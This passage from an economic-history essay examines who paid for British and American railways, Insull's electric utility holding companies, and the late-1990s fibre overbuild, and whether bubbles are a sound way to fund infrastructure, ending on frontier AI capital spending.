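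Early in 1867 railway shares fell again, almost as far, after investors discovered that several major railways had been hiding problems too. This time the government refused to step in, despite appeals from the industry, and left shareholders and creditors to sort out the losses. No single institution held enough of the risk for its failure to bring down the others.

Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, and the statistician William Newmarch both noticed odd things in the markets, but neither connected them to railways until it was almost too late. Odlyzko (2024), in *Bagehot's giant bubble failure*, blames this partly on disguised borrowing and partly on Bagehot's choice of statistics. Bagehot relied on faulty investment figures and overlooked better ones, some of which *The Economist* had printed. Promoters kept borrowing despite high interest rates because they were paying with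 other people's money. The building was also hard to see because it was spread across many small lines that no longer had to advertise for subscribers.

The information was public. In December 1862 a railway newspaper had printed a letter describing how contractors, banks and new companies drew each other deeper into debt. But the letter did not include an estimate of how much money was involved, and apparently nobody else made one.

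Shareholders and creditors of many individual railway companies lost heavily, but the industry average barely shows their losses because the new lines joined a network that was already large. Earnings on all railway capital fell from 4.37% in 1865 to 4.01% in 1867, and had recovered to 4.83% by 1872.

### How the companies combined

Railway companies began consolidating long before the failures of the 1860s. From 1845, many merged or leased their lines to other companies, and consolidation continued with the sale of contractors' lines to bigger neighbours. Large companies often bought a line to keep a rival from getting it, even when the line would never pay for itself.

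After running the railways during the First World War, the government passed an act in 1921 that combined about 120 companies into four regional groups from January 1923: the London, Midland and Scottish, the London and North Eastern, the Great Western and the Southern. By then the speculators of the 1840s were long dead, and the companies they had financed had changed hands several times.

American railways consolidated more through bankruptcy. They relied more on debt and less on shares than British railways did, so a fall in revenue quickly left them unable to pay interest. By the usual count, 89 of the country's 364 railways went bankrupt after the panic of 1873. In mid-1894, after the panic of 1893, receivers were running 192 railways with about 40,000 miles of line, nearly a quarter of the national network.

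A receiver was a court-appointed manager who kept the trains running while investors argued over who should bear the loss. Modern Chapter 11 bankruptcy grew out of this practice. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan drew up plans to cut a railway's interest payments. For example, a railway with $100 million of bonds at 6% owes $6 million a year in interest. If the bondholders accept $60 million of new bonds at 4% and $40 million of preferred shares, the railway owes only $2.4 million, and it can skip the preferred dividend in a bad year. Shareholders often had to put in more cash to keep a stake. The bankers frequently kept control afterwards and merged the reorganised lines into larger systems. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of American mileage.

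### France put the taxpayer behind the shareholder

French railways had private shareholders too, but the state chose the main routes. Under an 1842 law, it provided the land and built the roadbed, bridges and tunnels. Private companies laid the track and ran the trains under leases, and the lines would belong to the state when the leases ended. Morrison wanted Britain to copy the leases because he thought railway profits could eventually pay the interest on much of the national debt.

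In the 1850s the French government encouraged mergers that left six large railway companies. It then wanted them to build less promising lines, and in 1859 it agreed to guarantee the interest on the money they raised to do so. Investors would lend for a weak rural line because taxpayers guaranteed the interest. British contractors were about to solve the same funding problem with Lloyd's bonds. The Western company relied on the guarantee so heavily that the state took the company over in 1909.

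A few months after the 1866 crash, Bagehot wrote that he thought foreign methods of funding were fairer because they charged the property that gained value from a railway. The English method raised the money by "so to say defrauding the shareholders", he wrote, though he added that it was extremely good at getting railways built.

### Was it at least a good network?

The financial historian William Quinn thinks Britain also got a worse network because it paid for its railways through a bubble, while much of Europe planned them centrally. He told Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, that the design was very inefficient and still causes problems. Mark Casson designed an alternative 13,000-mile system that he argues would have matched the service of the 20,000 miles Britain had in 1914, for about 25% less money. Railway experts of the 1850s made similar guesses about the waste.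 Robert Stephenson, the leading engineer of the day, at first put it at 14% to 18% and later at about 25%.

Private investment in the railways was wasteful, but Odlyzko (2016) argues in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual* that government planners in the 1840s would probably have made the network worse, because they shared the investors' biggest mistake. Almost everyone believed that most passengers would travel between the large cities at each end of a line. The Manchester and Leeds Railway expected an average trip of 31 miles, but the actual average was 14. Robert Peel, prime minister in the early years of the 1840s mania, strongly favoured straight lines between big cities that bypassed the towns in between. French planners designed a network of trunk lines radiating from Paris. By the 1860s people understood local traffic somewhat better, and Odlyzko accepts that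 coordination could have helped then, since Parliament was still judging each scheme separately.

Some Victorians argued, much as modern defenders of bubbles do, that the public gained even where investors lost. In 1852 the engineer John Hawkshaw admitted that companies had wasted a great deal of money, but said this was nothing "in a national point of view" compared with the harm that government interference would have done. In a letter to *The Times* in June 1866, one writer argued that even an overpriced railway that ruined its investors left the nation better off, and that if Parliament stopped such schemes, the same people would probably put their money into something less useful.

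*The Times* itself disagreed that October, after details of the London, Chatham and Dover Railway's finances emerged. It said there could be no excuse for a process that had "inflicted ruin on innocent people". Thomas Coates, the contractors' warmest defender, was not neutral, since he claimed to have thought of Baxter's deposit trick first.

The letter writer's strongest point is that investors in the 1860s would have built very little if they had known what returns to expect. Britain would then have needed another way to pay for the railways, which could have taken a long time to agree on. But that does not show that the lines were worth their cost. Odlyzko told Harford that it is debatable whether the public's gains in the 1860s exceeded the investors' losses.

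The people who benefited from a railway were often not the ones who paid for it. Landowners and merchants regularly told parliamentary committees how much a new line would help their district, without having to buy shares in it. Sir Charles Wood, an MP, testified in favour of a line affecting the town he represented, but said he had never owned a railway share and did not intend to buy one.

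## What happened to the people who paid for power grids and fibre networks?

Like railways, power companies spent most of their money before they sold anything. They also had to build enough capacity for their busiest hour, because nobody could store electricity cheaply. A generator that ran only on winter evenings cost as much to buy as one that ran all day.

Samuel Insull understood this earlier than most of his rivals. A former private secretary to Thomas Edison, he left a senior post at General Electric in 1892 to run Chicago Edison, one of about thirty power companies in the city. Two years later, in Brighton, England, he learned about a meter that recorded a customer's peak demand as well as total use. *From Insull to Enron* (Cudahy and Henderson, 2005) explains that this let him separate the cost of providing capacity, which was by far the larger part, from the cost of fuel. Customers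 with short, sharp peaks were expensive to serve, while those who wanted power when other demand was low cost him little extra.

Suppose a district of shops needs 10 megawatts for lighting in the evening and a factory needs 10 megawatts during the day. If each has its own power station, together they pay for 20 megawatts of generating capacity. One company supplying both needs little more than 10, so it can undercut both stations and still earn a higher return on its investment. Bigger generators were also cheaper per unit of power in those years, which helped large companies further.

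Competition eliminated these savings because two companies with wires in the same street each paid for a full network but split the customers. Insull bought up his competitors in Chicago. In 1898 he told the industry's trade association that competition "frightens the investor" and makes capital expensive. He proposed giving each company its own territory while the state held its prices to cost plus a reasonable profit. His biographer McDonald writes in *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* (1958) that this call for public control shocked his contemporaries. By 1914, however, 45 states regulated utilities in some form, though not always electricity.

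Regulated monopoly largely settled that customers would repay the investors. Customers had no other supplier, and the regulator was supposed to set prices high enough to cover the cost of the plant.

### Debt on top of debt

A holding company exists to own shares in other companies. Insull set up Middle West Utilities in 1912 to buy small power companies outside Chicago. It raised money from the public while he kept control with a small investment of his own. A second holding company could then buy control of the first in the same way, and a third could buy control of the second.

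An invented example shows the effect on risk. An operating company owns power stations and wires worth $100 million. It takes in $20 million a year and spends $13 million on running costs. A holding company owns all its common shares, and a second holding company owns all the common shares of the first. Each of the three companies raises 60% of its money from bonds and preferred shares that pay 6%, and the rest from common shares.

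| $ million | Bonds and preferred shares | Common shares | Left for common shareholders | Left if revenue falls 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | 60 | 40 | 3.40 | 2.20 |
| First holding company | 24 | 16 | 1.96 | 0.76 |
| Top holding company | 9.6 | 6.4 | 1.38 | 0.18 |

In a good year the top company's shareholders earn about 22% on their money, although the plant earns only 7%. If revenue falls by 6% and running costs stay the same, the shareholders' income falls by 87%. Anyone who owns just over half of the top company's common shares, which cost about $3.2 million, controls all $100 million of plant.

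Real pyramids could have many more layers. Insull's top two companies eventually had six layers of others beneath them. In 1931, people controlled five of the biggest systems with common stock worth less than 1% of each system's assets, according to the SEC's *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995).

A few groups came to dominate the industry. Between 1929 and 1932, sixteen groups produced 76.4% of the electricity from privately owned plants, and three of them produced 44.5%. The SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* names the three as Insull's group, J. P. Morgan's United Corporation, and Electric Bond and Share.

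Insull sought investors among his own customers. He had run a very successful campaign to sell government bonds in Illinois during the First World War, and he later used similar methods to sell utility securities. The number of people in the state who held them rose from 50,000 in 1919 to nearly 500,000 in 1921. Salesmen told customers that their money was safe as long as the lights worked. Insull also compared a holding company to an investment trust, which spreads its money over many businesses. Owning power companies in many towns did protect investors if one town declined, but not if revenue fell everywhere at once.

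The holding companies were useful to the industry at first. In 1940, the economist James Bonbright credited them with raising capital more cheaply than small local companies could, planning across whole regions and sharing good engineers. He thought their unsound finances had just about cancelled out these advantages.

### Who lost money on Insull

Insull's downfall began with a fight for control. In 1928 he learned that Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier, had quietly built up a stake in his companies several times the size of his own. He added two more holding companies at the top to protect his control, and in 1930 agreed to buy Eaton out for $56 million. The Chicago banks could not lend him enough, so he borrowed $20 million in New York against his companies' shares. After the 1929 crash he had also promised President Hoover to spend an extra $200 million on construction to help the economy,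 and he had to borrow for that too.

Insull had said it was "practically inconceivable" that a slump would be disastrous for electric utilities. He was nearly right about the industry, whose revenue fell by only 6% in the Depression while manufacturers' revenue fell by 63%. But the companies at the top of his group could not withstand even a small drop. As share prices fell in 1931, these companies pledged everything they owned to their lenders, and in June 1932 Insull resigned from 85 directorships.

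Arthur Andersen, the auditor the New York banks brought in, also changed how Middle West accounted for depreciation. Insull had charged less for it than a manufacturer would have. Under the usual industrial method, Middle West had never made a profit. McDonald thought the banks wanted an excuse to take over, and he may have been right, but investors had still relied on profits that depended on an accounting choice.

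About 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders had money in Insull's companies. Taylor's *Losses to the Public in The Insull Collapse* (1962) followed the securities until the last reorganisation in 1946. By its figures, which Cudahy and Henderson quote, the public held $2.65 billion of them in 1932 and lost $638 million, or 24.1%. However, a government lawyer who watched clerks, teachers and farmers file their claims said that they had lost every penny. Nearly all the public's losses came from the holding companies and investment trusts. Time's *Shaken Empire (Cont'd)* reported that two of Insull's three big Chicago operating companies could still borrow easily during the crisis.

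Operating companies in other groups were not always so safe. The SEC counts 53 holding companies that went bankrupt between 1929 and 1936, along with 36 utilities with $345 million of securities held by the public. Customers probably paid for the holding-company pyramids too. Some holding companies sold engineering and management services to their own operating companies at profits of 50% to more than 300% of cost, and those charges could end up in electricity bills.

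Prosecutors put Insull on trial, and he was acquitted. His companies' collapse nevertheless helped persuade Congress to pass new laws.

### What the 1935 Act changed

State regulators could set a local company's prices but had little power over an owner that operated in thirty states. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 gave that job to the SEC. Companies that operated mainly in one state could usually get an exemption. The rest faced strict rules:

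- A holding company could generally own only one connected regional system, plus businesses closely related to it.
- It had to remove unnecessary layers and unfair voting arrangements.
- It needed the SEC's approval to issue securities or buy other utilities.
- It had to provide services to its operating companies at cost, and could not borrow from them.

The industry fought the law in court for eleven years. The SEC had largely finished simplifying the groups by 1952, although Encyclopedia.pub dates the end of Electric Bond and Share's break-up to 1961. The three biggest groups became about 45 regional, state and local companies. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

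The Act broke up the owners but left the local monopolies in place. Customers did well under this system for decades. The price of a kilowatt-hour, in 1993 dollars, fell from 60 cents in 1930 to 7 cents in 1970, though much of this was due to better technology. The holding companies had never found it worthwhile to connect most farms, and more than 90% of farms still lacked a central power supply in 1935. From 1936 the federal government offered cheap loans to build the lines.

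### A doubling every 100 days

Insull's companies borrowed too much against customers they really had. The fibre carriers of the late 1990s also expected far too many customers.

In April 1998 a US Department of Commerce paper reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In a 2010 message to a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko traced the claim to its source. The department had cited UUNet, WorldCom's internet business, by way of a paper from the software company Inktomi, which had credited Mike O'Dell, UUNet's chief scientist.

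Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold in four years, while traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) found in *Growth of the Internet* that the slower rate was about right. They estimated that US backbones, the main long-distance routes, carried 2,500–4,000 terabytes in December 1997. In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko (2002) put the figure for December 2001 at 40,000–70,000 terabytes, 16 or 17 times as much.

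These ranges are wide because nobody had complete data after the National Science Foundation's network closed in 1995. Larry Roberts, who had planned ARPA's network, thought traffic was growing by a factor of 2.7 to 4 a year, according to Caslon Analytics. Even at his top rate, traffic would have grown 256-fold in four years, about a hundredth of the growth implied by the 100-day claim.

Internet traffic grew roughly ninetyfold during 1995 and 1996. Growth then slowed to about a doubling each year, but many people kept using the old rate.

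Some of them had also misunderstood the claim. Odlyzko found that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore were mostly talking about UUNet's capacity, while the press and the public thought they meant traffic on the whole internet. At a 1998 conference, Sidgmore answered a question about traffic by talking about capacity, apparently without he or the questioner noticing. But Kevin Boyne, UUNet's chief operating officer, said in September 2000 that internet usage itself had doubled every three months for five years.

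Anyone could have tested that claim with a calculator. The science foundation's network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Doubling every three months for six years would have raised that to 250 million terabytes a month, or about 5 megabits a second, day and night, for each of the country's 150 million internet users. CAIDA, an internet research group, pointed out in 2001 that most people had slow dial-up modems and used them for about an hour a day.

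### Five hundred times the capacity

Carriers also applied the internet's growth rate to their entire networks. At the end of 1997 the internet used only about 10% of US long-distance bandwidth. Telephone calls used 45%, growing by 10% a year, and private business data lines used the other 45%, growing by 40%. If the internet doubled each year and the others kept to their own rates, the total after four years would be

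(0.10 × 16) + (0.45 × 3.84) + (0.45 × 1.46) ≈ 4

times its size in 1997. Odlyzko estimates that demand did grow about fourfold. In the same period carriers increased the length of fibre fivefold. New equipment, which sent many colours of light down a fibre at once, increased what each fibre could carry by a factor of 100. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold.

Anyone who believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days would have thought this too cautious, since the internet alone would have needed 2,500 times the whole capacity of 1997. At the actual rate of growth, the new equipment could have met the extra demand many times over without more fibre, although a new carrier would still have had to lay or rent some. In mid-2002 the busiest internet route in the world, between New York and Washington, had a capacity of about 140 gigabits a second, while a single fibre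 could carry 800. Noam's figure, that some carriers left more than 90% of their fibre unused, is therefore easy to believe.

Britain's academic network doubled its link to North America in 1998. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily figures and found that traffic had risen by less than a third, and that on weekdays the link went from nearly 60% full to about 35%. Yet the network had announced that usage had jumped to almost the new limit, which seemed to confirm what many people assumed, that new capacity would fill up as soon as it opened.

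By the late 1990s, experienced engineers at large networks knew that internet traffic was not doubling every 100 days, as was widely claimed, but they kept quiet. When Odlyzko asked them about it in 2010, some said they had not wanted to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. Managers at the carrier Genuity had feared that a lower figure would suggest the company was losing market share. The claim also helped engineers get bigger budgets. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko told AT&T's internet division that internet traffic was only doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so the company was gaining on its rivals, but many people at the meeting seemed disappointed.

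The internet also earned little relative to its traffic. In 2000 it brought in under $25 billion in the United States, about half as much as mobile phones, which carried a tiny fraction of the data. *Technology manias* (Odlyzko, 2008) puts physical investment in the US telecom bubble at about $150 billion, or 1.5% of GDP, and describes about $100 billion of long-distance fibre as a waste. It puts investment in the British railway mania of the 1840s at about 40% of GDP, so the fibre build-out was a far smaller burden on the economy.

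### The suppliers who lent to their customers

Some carriers bought equipment with money borrowed from its manufacturers. Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, was the most aggressive lender, according to Tech Monitor. Estimates of its lending vary, probably because some include credit that it had promised but customers had not yet used. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* says that Lucent committed $5.7 billion in 2000, while InternetNews' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel* says it extended $8.1 billion in all. Lucent's Canadian rival, Nortel, had commitments of $4.1 billion at the end of 2000.

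A supplier that lends customers the money to buy its products can mistake the resulting orders for independent demand. The orders make the market look healthy, which gives the supplier a reason to expand.

Nortel had extended $150 million in credit to NETtel, a small carrier that went bankrupt in October 2000. The highest bid for all of NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 and 2002 financial years, mostly because of loans and commitments from earlier years. It recovered $223 million in 2003. Lucent later settled a case in which the SEC accused it of a $1.1 billion accounting fraud, alleging that executives had given customers improper or undisclosed credits and other incentives to buy.

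Nvidia and other AI suppliers now invest in their customers too, though they usually buy shares or promise to buy capacity.

### Who ended up with the networks

Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom followed in July, after admitting it had disguised billions of dollars of running costs as capital spending. Odlyzko thinks creative accounting delayed the industry's collapse by about a year.

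Global Crossing said internet traffic was doubling each year, which was about right, while WorldCom claimed it was growing tenfold. Global Crossing still failed, because it was heavily in debt and its rivals had built for a much larger market, leaving too much capacity for anyone to charge a good price.

Singapore's ST Telemedia bought most of Global Crossing for a small fraction of what the network had cost to build. WorldCom's creditors exchanged their debt mainly for shares in the reorganised company, renamed MCI, which Verizon bought in 2006. Another carrier, Level 3, bought most of Genuity's business out of bankruptcy in 2003 and Global Crossing in 2011. CenturyLink, which had grown out of local telephone companies, bought Level 3 in 2017. Local phone companies, which had steady customers, were able to buy much of the long-distance industry.

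By 2002, carrying data across the country was cheap. A large customer paid about $150 a month for each megabit per second. Odlyzko calculated that at this price, a home broadband user's long-distance traffic cost the provider about $3 a month. Most of the cost of providing home broadband was in the last stretch to the house.

The fibre overbuild made bandwidth cheaper, which helped broadband providers and, later, companies that sent large amounts of data to homes, such as YouTube, which started in 2005, and Netflix, which began streaming in 2007. It is hard to know how much the overbuild helped them, because better equipment would have made bandwidth cheaper anyway.

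### The glass lasted longer than the electronics

Optical fibre is a strand of glass that can stay in use for decades. The lasers, receivers and routers attached to it determine how much data it carries, and in the late 1990s they went out of date within a few years. A carrier could multiply the capacity of an existing cable by replacing this equipment.

In 2002 Odlyzko expected the surplus of electronics to be a smaller problem than the surplus of fibre, because the equipment would become obsolete and carriers would have to buy more. He thought people should treat spare long-distance fibre as a free resource. If the networks were full in 1997 and all traffic doubled every year after 2001, demand would have taken another seven years to fill the capacity of 2001. An unpaid debt at 8% interest grows by 71% in seven years. The fibre would still have been usable by then, but the companies that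 had borrowed to lay it could not wait that long for customers. AI chips age more like the electronics, so their owners cannot hold a surplus for later customers in the same way.

### Captive customers and cheap resale

Power companies kept their local monopolies after the 1930s, and regulators set prices to cover their costs and a return on the money invested in power stations and wires. Customers therefore kept repaying that investment, even when the holding company that owned their power company had failed.

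Fibre carriers had no exclusive territories. Several laid cable along the same routes, and nobody guaranteed them a return. After the bankruptcies, what customers paid covered only the resale price of the networks, and the original shareholders and lenders paid the rest of the construction cost.

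## Are bubbles a good way to pay for infrastructure?

Broadband users got cheap bandwidth after 2002 partly because telecom investors had paid for far more fibre than anyone needed. Some people think this is a reasonable way to fund infrastructure. Harford reports that Jeff Bezos, whose company Amazon grew during the dot-com bubble, considers financial bubbles bad but industrial bubbles less bad and perhaps even good.

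### Innovators keep a few per cent

Much of the case for bubbles rests on the economist William Nordhaus's estimate of how much American innovators kept of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. His 2004 working paper put the share at 2.2%, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). Harford quotes 3.7%, which probably comes from a later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005). If so, 3.7% is the figure to use, though the difference hardly affects the argument. At 3.7%, everyone else, mostly consumers, received 26 times as much as the innovators.

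The project in the earlier example costs $100 billion and has a 5% chance of creating $10 trillion. On average it is worth $500 billion to society, but an investor who keeps 3.7% of that value can expect only $18.5 billion and should refuse. At that share, a project would have to be worth 27 times its cost to society to attract a rational investor. In a bubble, investors overestimate their share or plan to sell to someone else, so the project goes ahead.

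This calculation exaggerates the problem, because Nordhaus's 3.7% includes only the profits left after companies had recovered their investment and earned a normal return for capital and risk. It is also an average across very different kinds of innovation, from weather forecasting, where anyone can use the knowledge, to patented drugs. A railway can refuse to carry people without tickets, so its owners may keep more of its value than most inventors keep of theirs, at least until a rival builds a competing line.

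Nordhaus used his estimate to explain why dot-com investors lost money. He imagined productivity growth in computing, software and telecoms jumping from 5% to 15% a year. If the companies kept 90% of the gains, their value would rise by about $6 trillion, close to the actual increase between 1995 and 2000. On his postwar estimates, it would rise by only $400 billion. He called the investors' mistake the alchemist fallacy, after an alchemist who learns to make gold but forgets that everyone else will soon make it too.

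### Speculators and the state

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez describes a sequence that has repeated in five technological revolutions since the 1770s. In the "installation" period, financiers invest heavily in a new technology and its infrastructure until the bubble ends in a crash. Governments and companies then reorganise, and in the "deployment" period the technology spreads through the rest of the economy. On this view, later generations use infrastructure that investors paid for during the bubble.

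Perez's pattern rests on only five cases, and the British railways fit it awkwardly. The mania of the 1840s falls in the installation period, but the one in the 1860s came in the middle of what Perez treats as deployment. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI, calls comparisons with earlier technology booms "useful but dangerous".

William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, argues in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that nobody can calculate the return on a really new technology in advance, so progress depends on funders who don't need to. These include states pursuing goals such as defence or public health, and speculators who hope to resell at a higher price. The internet had both kinds of funder, first ARPA and later the shareholders of the fibre carriers.

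Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber defend bubbles more enthusiastically in *Boom* (2024). They think excessive caution has slowed technological progress, and that bubbles help by getting people to invest in related things at the same time. Suppose a cable company and a video company would each have to spend $10 million, and each would earn $15 million if both went ahead but nothing if only one did. Each may wait for the other indefinitely. If both believe online video is about to become enormously popular, both will build, even if the belief is exaggerated.

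Their examples include the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but governments paid for those and nobody could buy shares in them. These projects show what intense commitment can achieve, but are little help in judging whether a stock-market bubble is a good way to produce that commitment.

### What start-ups did after a boom

Better evidence comes from venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) tracked 12,285 American start-ups that received their first investment between 1985 and 2004, following them until the end of 2010. They compared companies funded in busy quarters with those funded in quiet ones.

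| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents from the first three years | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The last three rows cover only the companies that went public. Much of the difference in value comes from things like the state of the stock market when each company sold its shares. After adjusting for these, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that moving from a fairly quiet quarter to a fairly busy one added about $54 million to a company's value. The same move raised the chance of failure from 20% to 35%.

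Busy quarters might be times when riskier technologies happen to be available. To check, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much money buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds and university endowments tend to give money to buyout and venture funds together, so the two kinds of fund tend to raise more at the same time. The results held up when they used only the variation in venture investment that buyout fundraising predicted, and the estimated effects grew. Plentiful money itself seems to have led investors to back riskier and more original companies. The method would mislead if the optimism that helped buyout funds raise money also made investors bolder one to two years later.

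The same investors changed what they funded as the market heated up, but only the experienced ones had bigger successes to show for it.

One reason may be that start-ups raise money in stages, which lets their backers stop after a bad result. If backers fear that nobody will fund the next stage, they have to invest more at the start, which leaves them less to save by stopping. In a theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that this fear most harms the most novel projects, and that some technologies may need a hot market to get through their early years. Howell, Nanda and Lerner studied patents from 1976 to 2019 and found that young venture-backed companies produced work that was less original and less cited in recessions.

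These studies support booms more as a way to pay for experiments than as a way to pay for infrastructure. The average first investment in the sample was $5.5 million, and a start-up that failed had at least tried something different. A third railway between the same two towns costs far more, and investors learn very little from it.

### What bubbles waste

The financial historians William Quinn and John Turner (*Boom and Bust*, 2020) are less impressed by bubbles, and so is Odlyzko. Harford states the basic objection by asking why investors who buy because they fear missing out, or because they hope to unload their shares on someone else, would happen to choose what society needs.

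Railway promoters in the 1830s proposed trains driven by sails and by rockets. They also often chose to build what others were already building. The *Edinburgh Review* complained that "two, three or four rival lines have started simultaneously" between the same places. Hobart and Huber value shared enthusiasm because it brings complementary investments together, but it also brings duplicate ones.

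Fraud can make the waste worse. George Hudson paid dividends to existing shareholders out of money he had raised from new ones, which made his railway lines seem to deserve more capital than they did.

Some losses in a crash are transfers of money rather than waste. When a share falls from £120 to £20, whoever sold at £120 still has the buyer's money. But when two companies build the same route, nobody gets back the labour and iron used on the duplicate. Odlyzko estimates that physical investment in the telecom bubble was less than a tenth of the market value reportedly lost in the crash. The investment figure is the better guide to how much the country could have used for something else.

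Whether central planning would have wasted less is another matter, and Quinn and Odlyzko disagree about it in the case of the railways.

### When the lenders lose too

A $4 million loss may do much more damage if it falls on a bank rather than a shareholder. Suppose the bank has $8 million of its own capital behind $100 million of loans. The loss halves its capital, so it must raise more or cut its lending to about $50 million to restore the same ratio. If it cuts lending, businesses that had nothing to do with the bubble lose their loans.

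Quinn told Harford that a bursting bubble has limited effects when banks have stayed out of it, as they did in the 1840s. But the collapse of Overend, Gurney, a finance house rather than an ordinary bank, set off the panic of 1866, so checking that the banks are safe isn't enough.

Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, takes a harsher view of the 1840s, saying that the fall in railway spending pushed Britain into a nasty recession. He and Quinn could both be right. When construction on the scale of the 1840s stops, people lose their jobs even if every bank survives. But Britain also had poor harvests and a financial panic in 1847, so it is hard to say how much of the slump the railways caused.

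### Were the investors fooled?

Some economists think share prices can soar and crash without anybody being foolish. Pástor and Veronesi (2009) built a model of this in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*. Nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be, and a few small companies try it while everyone else watches. If it fails then, hardly anyone suffers, so investors accept a modest return for holding the shares. As good results come in, the whole economy becomes more likely to adopt the technology, and a disappointment would then hurt everyone. Investors can no longer escape that risk by owning other shares, so they want a higher return and pay less for the shares.

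In an invented example, investors expect a company to pay out $100 in ten years:

| Stage | Expected payout | Return investors require | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early trials | $100 | 8% | $46 |
| Good results | $120 | 8.5% | $53 |
| Adoption close | $130 | 12% | $42 |

In the model, the price rises and then falls even though the news is good throughout. Investors never expect the fall, but it looks inevitable afterwards because historians study the technologies that succeeded.

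Pástor and Veronesi found price and risk patterns that fit their model in American railway shares before the Civil War and in internet shares from 1992 to 2005. Between 1997 and 2002, for example, the Nasdaq index became about twice as sensitive to movements in the overall market.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its original code and found that the crash depends on an artificial assumption that the economy must either adopt the technology on one fixed date or never adopt it. Just before that date, a little good news can change the likely outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, and the shared risk jumps. When companies can adopt whenever they like, the risk builds gradually and prices keep rising. Pástor and Veronesi had also tested flexible timing, but they reported the ratio of share prices to the companies'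 assets, which does rise and fall, rather than the prices themselves.

Wang and Chen describe how sensible investors can also sustain a bubble by knowingly buying an overpriced share in the hope of reselling it. If they want a return of 8% a year and see a 20% chance each year that the overpricing will vanish, the overpricing has to grow by 35% a year while it lasts (1.08 ÷ 0.8 = 1.35). In the model in *Technological Growth and Asset Pricing* (Garleanu, Panageas and Yu, 2012), share prices move in cycles because companies need time to invest in a technology before they can use it.

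Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, do think that bubbles involve fools. They compared 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, including some that never set off a boom, because a study of bubbles alone can't show what causes them. They identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- Nobody knows how companies will make money from the technology, or which ones will.
- Investors can buy "pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend on that technology.
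- A persuasive story leads many people to the same hopeful view.
- Inexperienced investors are able to buy.

Early telephone shares did not meet the last condition. In 1879 Bell's company sold shares with a face value of $100 for $50 and, within months, after its settlement with Western Union, for $600. But twelve people owned more than half the company, and the average holding among the other investors had a face value of over $1,100, about three times a worker's yearly earnings. RCA's shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange. They rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932.

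The argument is somewhat circular because Goldfarb and Kirsch count a boom and crash as a bubble if many newcomers were entering the market and a recognisable story was circulating. Defining the outcome by prices alone, then testing whether an influx of newcomers predicts it, would be more convincing.

If Pástor and Veronesi's explanation is right, share prices should start to fall while company profits are still improving. But Gutierrez and Ready found that profits fell along with prices in the dot-com crash. For AI companies, both were still rising at the end of 2025.

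Trading records can help test whether inexperienced investors cause bubbles. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) cites evidence that venture funds handed their backers less than $4 billion in the third quarter of 1999 and more than $20 billion in the first quarter of 2000, as insiders became free to sell. This looks like experienced investors selling to newcomers. But a boom with some other cause would attract newcomers too, so researchers also need cases where small investors could not buy. If prices soared and crashed just as often in those cases, newcomers are probably not the cause.

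A wave of company failures is much weaker evidence of a bubble. Janeway and colleagues cite research on 46 new products, from cars to penicillin, in which many companies rushed into the market and most later left. This can happen simply because customers settle on one design.

Whether bubbles are a fair way to pay for infrastructure depends partly on whether investors understood the odds. Those who did made a bet and lost, but newcomers who believed a false story paid for other people's railways without meaning to.

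### What has to outlast the crash

The public gains from a bubble only if it leaves behind something that lasts, no matter who paid for it. Railway track beds and glass fibre lasted after their bubbles burst. The online toy shop eToys was deliberately losing money to build its brand when investors valued it at $7.7 billion in February 2000. It closed 13 months later, and a brand is worth little to a new owner once the shop has gone.

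Somebody also has to keep the assets running. A buyer will do this if the price is low enough and customers pay more than the running costs. If customers don't pay that much, only a subsidy will keep the service going, even if the buyer gets the assets for free. The law also affects whether services continue, as it did for the American railways that ran under receivers.

Finally, customers have to come before the assets wear out, and soon enough to justify building early. Suppose a line costs $100 million and ordinary investors would have built it seven years later anyway. At 5% interest, building it now costs an extra $5 million for each of those seven years. If passengers and owners together get $10 million a year in value during that time, the bubble has done some good, though the damage from the crash has to be subtracted. If they get only $3 million a year, the country would have been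 better off waiting, even if the line is full of passengers for the next century.

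## Who is paying for frontier AI now?

Four American companies build most of the computing capacity for frontier AI, and they still fund it mostly with cash from their older businesses. In October 2026, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned a combined $720–740 billion of capital spending for that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times what they spent in 2024. In July, the top of the range had been $745 billion.

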